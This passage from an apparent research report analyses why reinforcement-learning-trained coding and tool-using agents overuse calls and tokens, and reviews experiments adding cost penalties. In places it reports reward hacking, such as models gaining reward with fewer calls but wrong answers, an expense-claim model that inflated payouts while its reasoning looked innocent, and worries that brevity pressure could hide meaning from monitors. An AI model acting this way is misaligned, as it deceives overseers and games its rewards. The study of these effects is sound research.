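The average over all 56 arrangements is exactly zero. Most weaken the useless run a little, and a minority strengthen it by more. Crude credit assignment therefore adds a lot of noise, but it doesn't by itself make useless actions more common over time.

The noise can have lasting effects. Random pushes don't cancel perfectly over a finite training run, so the frequency of a useless action drifts, and with no penalty in the reward, nothing reduces it again. If every attempt comes to contain the action, the eight advantages sum to zero and training has nothing to compare the action with. Adding a penalty at that point wouldn't help, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels an equal penalty on all eight attempts. But noise should make the action more common in some training runs and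 less common in others, so it is a poor explanation for a habit that appears every time researchers repeat the training, or one that agents from several developers share.

On average, training reinforces an action with even a small real benefit, such as the test run that raises the success rate from 0.900 to 0.902, but only very weakly. At that success rate, the result of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it would take about 90,000 attempts, half with the run and half without, for a gain of 0.002 to equal its own standard error. A gain of 0.02 would need about 900. Training should therefore pick up checks that add a percentage point or two far more reliably than checks that add almost nothing. Even a check that adds two points can be wasteful if it makes the agent read a very long log.

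Rewarding the action itself has a much stronger effect. Suppose a grader adds 0.05 whenever the transcript contains a final test run, and the reward still ignores cost. The test run then raises the expected score even if it lowers the chance of success by slightly less than five percentage points. If it has no effect on success, training still favors it on average, as long as some attempts include it and others don't. The zoom bonus in the image experiment by Kim, Tan and Kim worked this way, and OpenAI's "calculator hacking" may be an example in a deployed model.

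### Useless actions that accompany success

A useless action can also become more common because it tends to occur in attempts that succeed for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails, though he had not selected for either.

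Suppose an agent starts half its attempts by reproducing the bug. These careful attempts pass 80% of the time, and 60% of the careful attempts include a useless rerun of the tests. The other half start with a hasty edit, pass 40% of the time, and include the rerun 20% of the time. The rerun doesn't affect whether an attempt passes in either group, yet it appears in 47% of successes and 30% of failures. As training makes the careful start more common, the rerun becomes more common too.

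In this example, the share of attempts that include the rerun rises from 40% to 60%, and stops rising once every attempt starts carefully. Among careful attempts, the rerun is as common in failures as in successes, so training doesn't make it any more frequent. Hitchhiking can spread a habit the model already has, but it can't easily make the agent do an occasional rerun every time.

Soubki and colleagues derive an exact rule for this kind of change, and it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, it reduces to

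change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, *s*).

Here *s* is the amount of the trait in an attempt, for example 1 if the attempt contains the rerun and 0 if it doesn't. The weight ω is the attempt's probability after the training update divided by its probability before it. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the attempts that became more likely also tended to have the trait. For traits inside the network there is a second term, because an update can change how the model represents the same trait.

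They first checked the rule in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality score. The trait was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They also trained a small language model on school arithmetic problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that were unrelated to reward at the start stayed close to their initial levels overall, as expected from the zero-average argument, though some moved for a while. The rule's estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. However, the run lasted only 20 updates, and the rule can explain an update only by using the probabilities after it. The rule therefore can't forecast whether an agent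 will pick up a habit over the rest of its training.

The hitchhiking account also suggests a remedy. Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the unwanted trait from the reward, in the same form as the cost term above. Careful attempts without the rerun would then score best, and training could separate care from rerunning, provided the agent sometimes does one without the other.

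### Habits carried over from other tasks

A language model uses the same network for every task, so it may learn an action on a task that rewards it and repeat it on one where it is useless. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the general principle that tendencies carry over more between domains that are more similar.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then tested the models on 512 questions where the suggestion was always wrong.

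Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong one. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. The first group had presumably done better in training by following suggestions than by attempting the arithmetic, and they kept following them when this no longer worked. An agent could similarly learn to reopen files from projects where its first reading often missed something. The comparison is loose, however, because following a suggestion replaces work, while reopening a file adds to it.

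Carry-over also makes it hard to choose a penalty. Suppose that a full test run before finishing adds 0.10 to the chance of success on 30% of the training tasks and nothing on the rest. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the average gain is 0.03, and an outcome-only reward makes the agent more likely to do the test run on every task. A penalty of 0.05 per test run lowers the average to −0.02, and training then makes the agent less likely to do it on every task, including those where the gain is twice the penalty. To act well on both kinds of task, the agent has to learn where the test run helps.

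Current models are not good at telling when they need a tool. For each model, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* sorted school arithmetic problems into easy ones, which the model could solve at least half the time without a Python tool, and hard ones, which it could not. Four models whose reinforcement learning had included tool use made an average of 1.42 tool calls on easy problems and 1.57 on hard ones. Tools raised accuracy on the hard problems from 18.3% to 29.1% but lowered it on the easy ones from 93.2% to 89.9%.

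Those changes in accuracy come partly from how the problems were sorted. A problem that a model solved by luck without the tool counts as easy, and its score would tend to fall on a second try even if the model still had no tool. The similar call rates are stronger evidence, and they are what one would expect if a habit that helps on hard problems carries over to easy ones. But general-purpose open models, which were not trained specifically for this kind of tool use, showed much the same pattern, with 0.86 calls on easy problems and 0.93 on hard ones, so the carry-over may begin before this stage of training. The evidence also comes from arithmetic, where a model can often do without the tool, whereas a coding agent has to open an unfamiliar file to know what it contains.

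The variety of training tasks may affect which habits become more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward seeking.

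A toy model in *Physics of RL* illustrates why. A skill that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while a general habit of reasoning about reward can be reinforced in all of them. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between training that makes it dominate and training that doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

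If this is right, training on hundreds of kinds of task could favour an agent that does whatever graders usually like, such as displaying its checks, over one that learns when each project needs them. But a reader commenting on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, and arithmetic is not reward seeking. A habit of rerunning tests could spread across environments in the same way, so overuse is not evidence of reward seeking.

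### Dividing by length

The examples so far gave every attempt the same weight regardless of its length. The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so that long attempts don't dominate the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that, as a side effect, this division may make incorrect responses progressively longer.

Take two failed attempts that both have an advantage of −1.29. If the agent wrote 2,000 tokens in one and 10,000 in the other, the push on each token is

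−1.29 / 2,000 ≈ −0.00065 in the short attempt, and

−1.29 / 10,000 ≈ −0.00013 in the long one.

Each token in the long failure gets a fifth of the penalty. Among successes, each token in a short attempt gets more of the positive advantage because there are fewer tokens to share it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the result as an incentive for short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

It also reports an experiment with a simpler training method that spreads credit over tokens in the same way. Models that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in GRPO, which tends to favour shorter responses when training uses only successes and longer ones when it uses only failures.

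For a coding agent, this could encourage long, hopeless runs. If the agent keeps searching and retrying after it has gone off track, the added length reduces the penalty on each token it wrote. Training still makes long failures less likely, but discourages them less strongly than short ones.

The effect is a much weaker explanation for needless work in successful runs, where dividing by length favours brevity. But this may discourage tool calls only slightly. If training counts only the tokens that the model wrote, a command that opens a 10,000-token file adds just a few dozen tokens to the length.

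Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), and reported that it used tokens more efficiently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that Dr. GRPO makes two changes. It no longer gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which had given extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. The guide recommends Dr. GRPO to developers who see responses getting longer while accuracy stays the same.

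The correction doesn't fix the credit-assignment problem. In the group of eight, Dr. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625. The advantages of the five attempts with the useless test run sum to +0.875, so training on that batch still makes the test run more likely.

Dividing by length may not be the main cause of tool overuse. DAPO, another successor to GRPO, gives every token in a group the same weight, which removes the discount for long failures. The experiments in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used DAPO, and tool calls still increased during training.

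### Vestigial reasoning

The causes above could make a needless action spread, and a related argument, known as "vestigial reasoning", may explain why it would stay. The argument was first made about the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Some of the text that reinforcement learning strengthens may stop being useful later in training but remain anyway, like an organ that has lost its function.

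The standard example is a model that learns to approve or reject loan applications by a secret rule, such as approving applicants who are Canadian. Early in training, the model is more likely to approve a Canadian if its reasoning mentions nationality, so those attempts earn more reward and the mentions become more common. Eventually the model learns to apply the rule without writing anything down. From then on, mentioning nationality doesn't affect the reward, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

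Experimenters tested this by making the fully trained model answer immediately, with no reasoning. It gave similar answers most of the time, with a small loss of accuracy. In a similar informal experiment, a model filing expense claims was rewarded for larger payouts and penalized for writing down a plan to lie. It kept inflating its claims while its reasoning looked innocent, even when the experimenter deleted the reasoning. Both results are evidence that a model can write text it doesn't need. They are weaker evidence about why it writes that text, because models already write out their reasoning before this kind of training begins.

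For example, a coding agent might often misremember long files early in training, so that reopening a file just before an edit raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. Training makes this rereading a habit. Later, the agent becomes good enough to work from the first reading, and rereading no longer helps. On average, training then neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, so the agent keeps rereading as often as before. Researchers could test this by blocking repeated file reads in an early and a late version of the same agent. If rereading helped only early in training, only the early version should get worse.

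Critics doubt that this happens often. They suspect that most known examples involve models working outside their training conditions, or rewards that depended on more than the outcome, and that ordinary outcome training would usually remove unhelpful tokens. Some results fit their view. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, use of the zoom tool nearly disappeared without any penalty, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), tool calls fell during training with a reward that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

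One reason for such declines is that extra tokens usually make an attempt more likely to fail, even when the reward doesn't count them, because the attempt can overrun its context window or time limit. In an OpenAI experiment with coding tasks, a model began leaving words such as "the" and "is" out of its reasoning, which would be odd if length had no effect on success. Defenders of the vestigial argument reply that overlong attempts may fail often enough to teach a general habit of dropping small words, but that any particular useless line of thought seldom causes an overrun, so training doesn't remove it. This implies that the limits should reduce waste when a coding agent's run comes close to them, but do little to prevent a repeated test in a short run.

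Both sides expect that a penalty on length would remove most vestigial text, but they disagree about whether developers should apply one to reasoning. Some fear that pressure to be brief would teach models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, which would make them harder to monitor. Others answer that long texts leave more room to hide things. The worry about monitoring applies less to tool calls, since a monitor loses little information if an agent stops running the same test twice. But a penalty on calls alone could lead the agent to replace a quick file search with pages of guesswork, so the penalty would have to count reasoning tokens as well.

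## Training experiments with and without a cost in the reward

Several research groups have trained language models with a reward based only on success, then repeated or continued the training with a penalty for tool calls or tokens. In most of these experiments, the models used more calls or tokens without the penalty, and a carefully designed penalty removed much of the excess with little or no loss of accuracy. The models mostly solved mathematics problems or looked up facts, but one experiment from September 2026 used coding agents and had a similar result.

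### More calls when only the answer counts

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tracks tool use during training. The researchers gave a Python tool to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B). They first trained the models to imitate worked examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, and the model could use the tool in up to 16 turns per problem. The researchers tracked progress on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. During training, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool turns per problem. Tool use grew fastest in the 3B model.

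Some of this increase could have been useful, so the researchers needed a limit beyond which tool use was no longer justified. They had the model attempt each problem 1,024 times before reinforcement learning. Their limit, tool@1024, is the largest number of tool calls in any correct attempt at a problem, averaged over the problems. After training, all three models exceeded it.

The limit is generous because even a correct attempt can contain wasted calls. But it is too strict in leaving out problems the earlier model never solved, which have no correct attempt to count and probably need the most calls. Suppose the earlier model solved 40 of the 60 problems, with a maximum of 4 calls on each, so that tool@1024 is 4. If the trained model needs 4 calls on those problems and 10 on the other 20, which it has only now learned to solve, its average of 6 exceeds the limit even though it wastes no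 calls.

The table gives the models' accuracy, with the number of tool calls per problem in brackets. It also includes results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and results from a later phase of training with a penalty.

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original model | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome-only reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
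| 7B, penalty added | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, original model | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome-only reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, penalty added | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

With no penalty, the 32B model halved its tool calls on school arithmetic and more than doubled them on the competition problems, which looks more like learning where the tool helps than like overuse. The 7B model made more calls on everything, including the arithmetic. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a smaller increase on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning raised tool use from less than one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy also improved.

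### A penalty of 0.05 per call

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* then continued training the 7B and 32B models with a different reward. A wrong answer still scored −1 and a right one +1, but a right answer now lost 0.05 for each tool call, up to 16 calls. A right answer with 16 calls therefore scored 0.2, far better than a wrong answer.

Across the three benchmarks, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32B model's average fell from 2.8 calls to 1.1 according to the paper, although the benchmark figures above average 2.6 before the penalty. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. The largest accuracy loss was the 7B model's 4.2 points on AIME 2024, which is little more than one of the benchmark's 30 problems.

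By the end of training, the models didn't need most of their tool calls. This is good evidence that needless calls persist when the reward doesn't penalize them, and that even a small penalty removes them. It is weaker evidence about why the calls increased, because the penalty came only after the models had trained without one. The extra calls may have helped the models find right answers early in training and become unnecessary later, as in the vestigial argument. Training two copies from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without, would be a better test.

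When the researchers added the penalty, they also doubled the number of attempts in each group from 16 to 32. In a separate check, they trained 7B models with groups of 8, 16 and 32 attempts, and the average number of calls stayed between 4.7 and 5.1. The paper describes this check as a study of its new reward but doesn't make clear whether the penalty applied. If it didn't, the check rules out group size as the cause of the fall in calls. If it did, the penalty had almost no effect in those runs, which would be hard to reconcile with the main result.

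*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* also compares finished models from different developers. On easy arithmetic, four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools made 65% more tool calls than six general-purpose open models. This gap is poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the two groups differ in much more than their rewards and a single model accounts for the gap. ReTool-32B made 3.09 calls per easy problem, while the other three averaged 0.87, nearly the same as the general-purpose models' 0.86.

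### Do models misjudge what they know?

The paper's other explanation is that models underestimate their own knowledge. To measure that knowledge, the researchers had each model answer every question 1,024 times without a tool. They call the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1, avg@1024.

Tool use had no consistent relationship with how often a model answered a question correctly without the tool. If models could recognize what they can do alone, they should make fewer calls on questions they usually get right without help. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without help, more than on questions it rarely got right. On questions they answered correctly less than 20% of the time without help, where the tool would have been most useful, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often didn't call it at all.

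This is convincing evidence that the models used the tool in the wrong places. The evidence that they misjudged their own ability is weaker, because avg@1024 measures how often a model is right, not how confident it is. A model could be confident of its answer and still call the tool out of habit.

The researchers tried to correct the supposed misjudgment with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. They generated 1,024 attempts at arithmetic problems and paired attempts that used the tool at most once with attempts at the same problem that used it excessively. After training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer tool calls and its average accuracy with tools rose by 3%, while Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and its average accuracy with tools rose by 1%. On GSM8K, ReTool-32B's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%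 as its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem.

Those results are impressive for a short round of training, but they don't show which of the two explanations is right. Training that always prefers the attempt with fewer calls works much like a penalty on calls. It would reduce tool use whether the model had misjudged its knowledge or had learned that extra calls weren't penalized. To test the misjudgment theory, researchers would have to improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy without rewarding it for using fewer calls.

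As noted earlier, sorting problems by a model's own score exaggerates tools' apparent harm on easy ones, and the effect can be large. For the comparison between models, the researchers used the same eight tool-free attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. If it succeeds at least four times in eight, the problem counts as easy, and its average score in those cases is 61%. Otherwise the problem counts as hard, with an average score of 31%. In a fresh set of eight attempts, the average would be 50% either way. A tool that did nothing would therefore appear to lower scores by 11 points on easy problems and raise them by 19 on hard ones.

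The distortion is smaller for problems that a model nearly always solves, which make up most of the easy group. It matters more for the hard group, which contained 49 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems for ReTool-32B. Sorting by avg@1024 largely avoids the distortion, because a score averaged over 1,024 attempts has a standard error of less than two percentage points. With that sorting, using tools still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions with scores above about 0.8, so some of the harm is probably real.

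On easy AIME problems, the models trained to use tools gained 13 points on average, although one of them had only one easy problem and another had four. But GPT-5.2 fell from 99.8% to 52.3% when it could use the tool. Sorting the problems by difficulty can't produce a drop that large. A fault in how the test connected the model to its tool seems at least as likely a cause as distraction by an unnecessary calculation.

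These experiments cover only mathematics with a Python interpreter, as the researchers acknowledge. For coding agents, avg@1024 without tools would be close to zero on most tasks and would not show whether an agent needed to open a file a second time.

### Rewarding correct answers with few calls

A year earlier, *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward that compares each attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest tool calls. The method, called OTC for "optimal tool calls", multiplies the usual reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) by a coefficient that depends on the number of calls.

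In the version for GRPO, let *n* be the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, and *m* the number in the current attempt. If *n* is at least 1, the coefficient simplifies to

sin(π × *m* / (*m* + *n*)),

which equals 1 when *m* = *n* and falls as *m* grows. A separate formula covers questions that the model has already solved without a tool. With the limit of four calls that the researchers used for search, a correct answer earns:

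| Calls used | Best so far: none | Best so far: 1 | Best so far: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The tool score is multiplied by the correctness score, so a wrong answer earns no reward, however few calls the model made. Wang, Qian and colleagues also tried adding the two scores. The model then increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, which is reward hacking even under a strict definition.

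The multiplied reward was tested against existing methods that reward only correctness. A 7B mathematics model with a Python tool averaged 0.7 calls per AIME 2024 problem when trained with the multiplied reward, compared with 2.1 when trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was 36.7% in both cases. On AIME 2025, the multiplied reward lowered the average from 2.1 calls to 0.8, and the model got one fewer of the 30 problems right. For a 7B model with a search tool, it lowered the average on a set of factual questions from 3.3 calls to 1.0, and accuracy went from 44.9% to 44.6%.

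The search experiments had a confound because the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to use tools only when necessary. They did not change the prompt in the Python experiments, where tool calls fell by 41% to 67%, so the new reward can evidently reduce calls on its own.

Smaller models had less consistent results. On the same factual questions, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5% with one training algorithm and rose from 40.4% to 44.4% with another. The paper's main measure, correct answers per tool call, can improve even when accuracy falls. It rose by 51% with the first algorithm because the number of calls fell by a larger proportion than accuracy did.

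Wang, Qian and colleagues argue that tool use with no penalty in the reward also stops models from developing their own abilities. In a student project on this problem, a very small model that always had a calculator during training solved 3.6% of number puzzles without it, while a copy that gradually lost access to it during training solved 36.8%.

### When giving up pays

A penalty can do worse than remove a few useful calls. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for fixing a bug and 0 for failing, and training subtracts a fixed amount for every call in every attempt. It fixes easy bugs 90% of the time with 10 calls and hard bugs 30% of the time with 20 calls. It can also stop at once, with no calls and no fix, for a score of 0. The expected scores are:

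| Penalty per call | Trying an easy bug | Trying a hard bug | Stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0 |

When the penalty exceeds 0.015, the agent scores higher by giving up on hard bugs. At 0.05, it still scores higher by trying easy bugs than by giving up on them. But an agent that can't tell easy bugs from hard ones would average −0.15 if it tried every bug, so it would score higher by giving up on all of them.

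The danger is greatest early in training. If the agent at first fixes only 5% of hard bugs with its 20 calls, giving up earns a higher reward on average once the penalty exceeds 0.0025, a sixth of the later threshold. After the agent learns to stop immediately, it no longer makes the attempts that could have taught it to fix those bugs. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a strong penalty early in training may discourage a model from trying its tools at all, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help.

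Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect on training. Suppose four attempts at a bug all fail, after 5, 10, 15 and 30 calls. With a penalty of 0.001 per call, their rewards are −0.005, −0.010, −0.015 and −0.030, and their advantages are about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. A penalty of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The failure with the fewest calls gets an advantage almost as large as the +1.22 that each of the four successes got in the earlier group of ten.

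The simplest way to avoid rewarding quick failures is to penalize tool calls only in successful attempts. A failure then scores the same whether it takes 5 calls or 50. The penalty must also be small enough that a success scores higher than a failure. A flat penalty of 0.05 per call works with the 16-turn limit in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, but a coding agent that fixed a bug in 30 calls would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is lower than a failed attempt if failures score 0.

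Penalizing searches only when the answer is correct doesn't prevent every loss of accuracy either. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 35% of the time alone and 40% of the time with one search. If it has ever answered correctly without searching, the OTC reward for a correct answer with one search is 0.87. Searching therefore has an expected reward of 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.35, no better than answering alone, so OTC gives the model no incentive to make a search that raises its accuracy by five percentage points. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the search costs and what a correct answer is worth.

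### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Chen and colleagues designed their method, EAPO, to avoid teaching a model to shun its tools. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and in at least two of them the researchers forbid and disable the tools. Otherwise, models rarely try to answer without tools, so training provides little evidence of whether they could. This step also keeps some variety among the 16 attempts, which GRPO needs to compare different ways of working.

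EAPO then makes the penalty weaker on questions the model finds hard. Let *d* be the share of the 16 attempts that fail. The method multiplies an attempt's reward by

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*^−(*c* − *c*min),

where *c* is the number of calls in the attempt and *c*min is the fewest in any correct attempt. If nine tenths of the attempts succeed, one call more than the minimum reduces the reward for a correct answer to 43% of its full value. If only a tenth succeed, the attempt keeps 94%. Early in training, when the model fails most questions, the penalty therefore has little force. In a third change, EAPO gives extra weight to tokens about which the model was unsure in correct attempts, and to tokens about which it was confident in wrong ones.

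Compared with GRPO, EAPO reduced tool calls by 18% for the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and by 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over nine benchmarks. Performance improved by 7% to 10%. For the 7B model, the entire reduction came from questions that required looking up facts, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, the model made 0.96 calls with GRPO and 0.99 with EAPO.

Chen and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, which gives the closest comparison of rewards with and without a penalty. When they removed only the penalty, the 7B model's searches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, rose from 1.99 to 3.49. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On the MATH benchmark, calls hardly changed (1.03 and 1.06), and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. In this experiment, the reward without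 a penalty led to many needless searches but very few needless calculations. This differs from the sharp rise in Python calls in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, so the effect of leaving out the penalty depends on the tool, the tasks and the details of the training.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) separates accuracy and efficiency more completely. Its method, for models that work with images, handles the two goals through different channels, so the model learns to solve tasks before it learns to do without tools. The resulting model, Metis, made orders of magnitude fewer tool calls and was also more accurate.

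### Coding agents with a cost in the reward

Very little published work compares coding agents trained with and without a cost in the reward. The most direct comparison is Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, who describe their work as one of the first attempts to train coding agents to use fewer tokens while preserving their success rate. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 640 software tasks in several programming languages, with Claude Code as the harness. One copy of each model learned by GRPO with a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Another learned with a method called HERO, which adds a cost. The results on SWE-bench Verified are averages over three repetitions, with the average number of tokens per task in millions:

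| Model | Before this training | Success-only reward | Cost added (HERO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 32.8%, 4.5M | 37.4%, 6.8M | 40.0%, 4.5M |
| 9B | 45.0%, 4.5M | 47.0%, 5.9M | 49.2%, 3.5M |
| 35B | 57.2%, 2.9M | 59.2%, 5.2M | 60.6%, 2.7M |

With the success-only reward, token use rose by between 31% and 79%, while the share of issues resolved rose by between 2.0 and 4.6 percentage points. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine languages), where token use rose by between 40% and 90%. These totals include text the model rereads. If they grow with the square of the number of calls, about a third more calls would be enough to raise token use by 79%.

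This is the strongest evidence so far that a reward without a cost can make a coding agent use more tokens. It also suggests that most of the increase was unnecessary, since the copies trained with a cost resolved more issues with fewer tokens. However, HERO changes several parts of the training at once, and the comparison doesn't show how the success-only reward raised token use. Small real benefits from the extra tokens, habits carried over from other tasks and weaker penalties for long failures are all possible causes. The models are also much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents.

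HERO has safeguards against the problems described above. It compares an attempt's token use with the median among attempts that had the same outcome, so that a success doesn't look efficient merely because failures tend to be long. For the two smaller models, the cost affects a task only when more than 60% of the attempts succeed, and its weight rises linearly to 0.3 when all of them do. For the 35B model, the threshold is 80% and the maximum weight is 0.1. Training never discourages a successful attempt or encourages a failed one, regardless of length.

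Li and colleagues trained the 4B model with the cost and its comparison with the median, but without the success-rate threshold and the rule about successful and failed attempts. Token use fell to 2.1 million per task, and the success rate fell from 32.8% before training to 29.2%. Giving up on hard tasks could explain both declines, but the averages alone don't prove that the agent did this. With the full method, the model's token use rose until training step 40 and then fell, while its success rate stayed high. Some of the extra work may therefore have been useful while the agent was still learning.

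HERO also penalizes particular turns. Li and colleagues observed that unproductive turns tended to have low entropy, which means that the model was nearly certain of each token it wrote. They marked a turn as unproductive if it repeated the previous turn's tool calls exactly, belonged to a stretch of at least 15 turns of only reading and searching, or produced a tool error. HERO penalizes the 20% of turns with the lowest entropy. Leaving out this penalty lowered the 4B model's success rate from 40.0% to 37.8% and raised its token use from 4.5 to 4.9 million. The penalty therefore helped in this experiment, although it seems risky because an agent may also be certain about a routine step that it needs, such as running the tests after an edit. Agents trained with HERO also had fewer of all three kinds of unproductive turn than either the original model or the one trained with the success-only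 reward.

The repetition rule would miss much of the waste in the report's first example. It detects a test run that immediately follows an identical one, but not a file reread two steps later or an unrequested summary. The experiment is better evidence about total token use than about any one habit.

Penalties designed for other tasks worked less well on software. Li and colleagues tried four earlier methods on the 4B model. On SWE-bench Verified, two of them matched the success rate of the success-only reward but reduced its token use by less than a tenth. The other two reduced token use below that of the original model but lost almost all the improvement from training. One of these was OTC, which had worked well on search and mathematics. The agent trained with OTC resolved 32.4% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, and its success rate on the multilingual tasks fell from 20.0% before training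 to 17.0%.

Other developers include some penalty for length in the reward as part of a larger training recipe. In *SWE-Master* (2026), about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns during training. The researchers made the agent submit whatever it had and halved the reward for these submissions. Like the step penalty that Golubev and colleagues used, this discourages very long runs, but a repeated test does not reduce the reward if the run ends before the limit.

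In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research trained a 4B coding agent with a penalty based on the logarithm of length, to make the model's own text concise. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds the same penalty as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each additional token increases the penalty less in a long attempt. FrogNano resolved 61.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but that result also reflects a new harness and training tasks matched to the agent's ability.

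A commercial coding agent also has a cost in its reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on a weighted total, *x*, of the tokens in the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output and its final message, plus the numbers of tool calls and turns. The penalty is

((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* control how quickly the curve flattens. For illustration, take *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5. The penalty is then 2 when *x* is 3, 4 when *x* is 8, and 6 when *x* is 15. The first 3 units of effort cost as much as the 7 units between 8 and 15. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort more on a quick request than on a task that takes hundreds of calls.

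This penalty covers the contents of files the agent opens as well as the model's own text. If Composer 2 still rereads files needlessly, the cause can't be the lack of a penalty, although the penalty could be too weak. Cursor says the model learned efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls in parallel, but gives no figures for this effect. Like Dr. GRPO, Cursor's training method doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation would greatly exaggerate small differences in behavior between equally correct attempts, just as it magnified a tiny penalty in the group of four failures.

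Rewarding particular behaviors also carries risks. In a student project on code repair, bonuses for testing and similar habits led a small controller to use 31% of its steps to run tests, compared with 8% under a reward that penalized cost. With the bonuses, its success rate fell to zero. Cursor directly penalizes some poor uses of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, its researchers also saw the model begin to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. They sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor doesn't attribute the long comments to the length penalty, but a penalty that was heavier for reasoning than for code would give a model an incentive to move its reasoning into comments.

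## Tests of whether agents act on a guess about their grader

An agent may rerun passing tests from habit or to please a grader. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what the agent believes about its grader and seeing whether its behavior changes. Neither a trajectory nor the effect of a token penalty can show which explanation is right.

### Teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs

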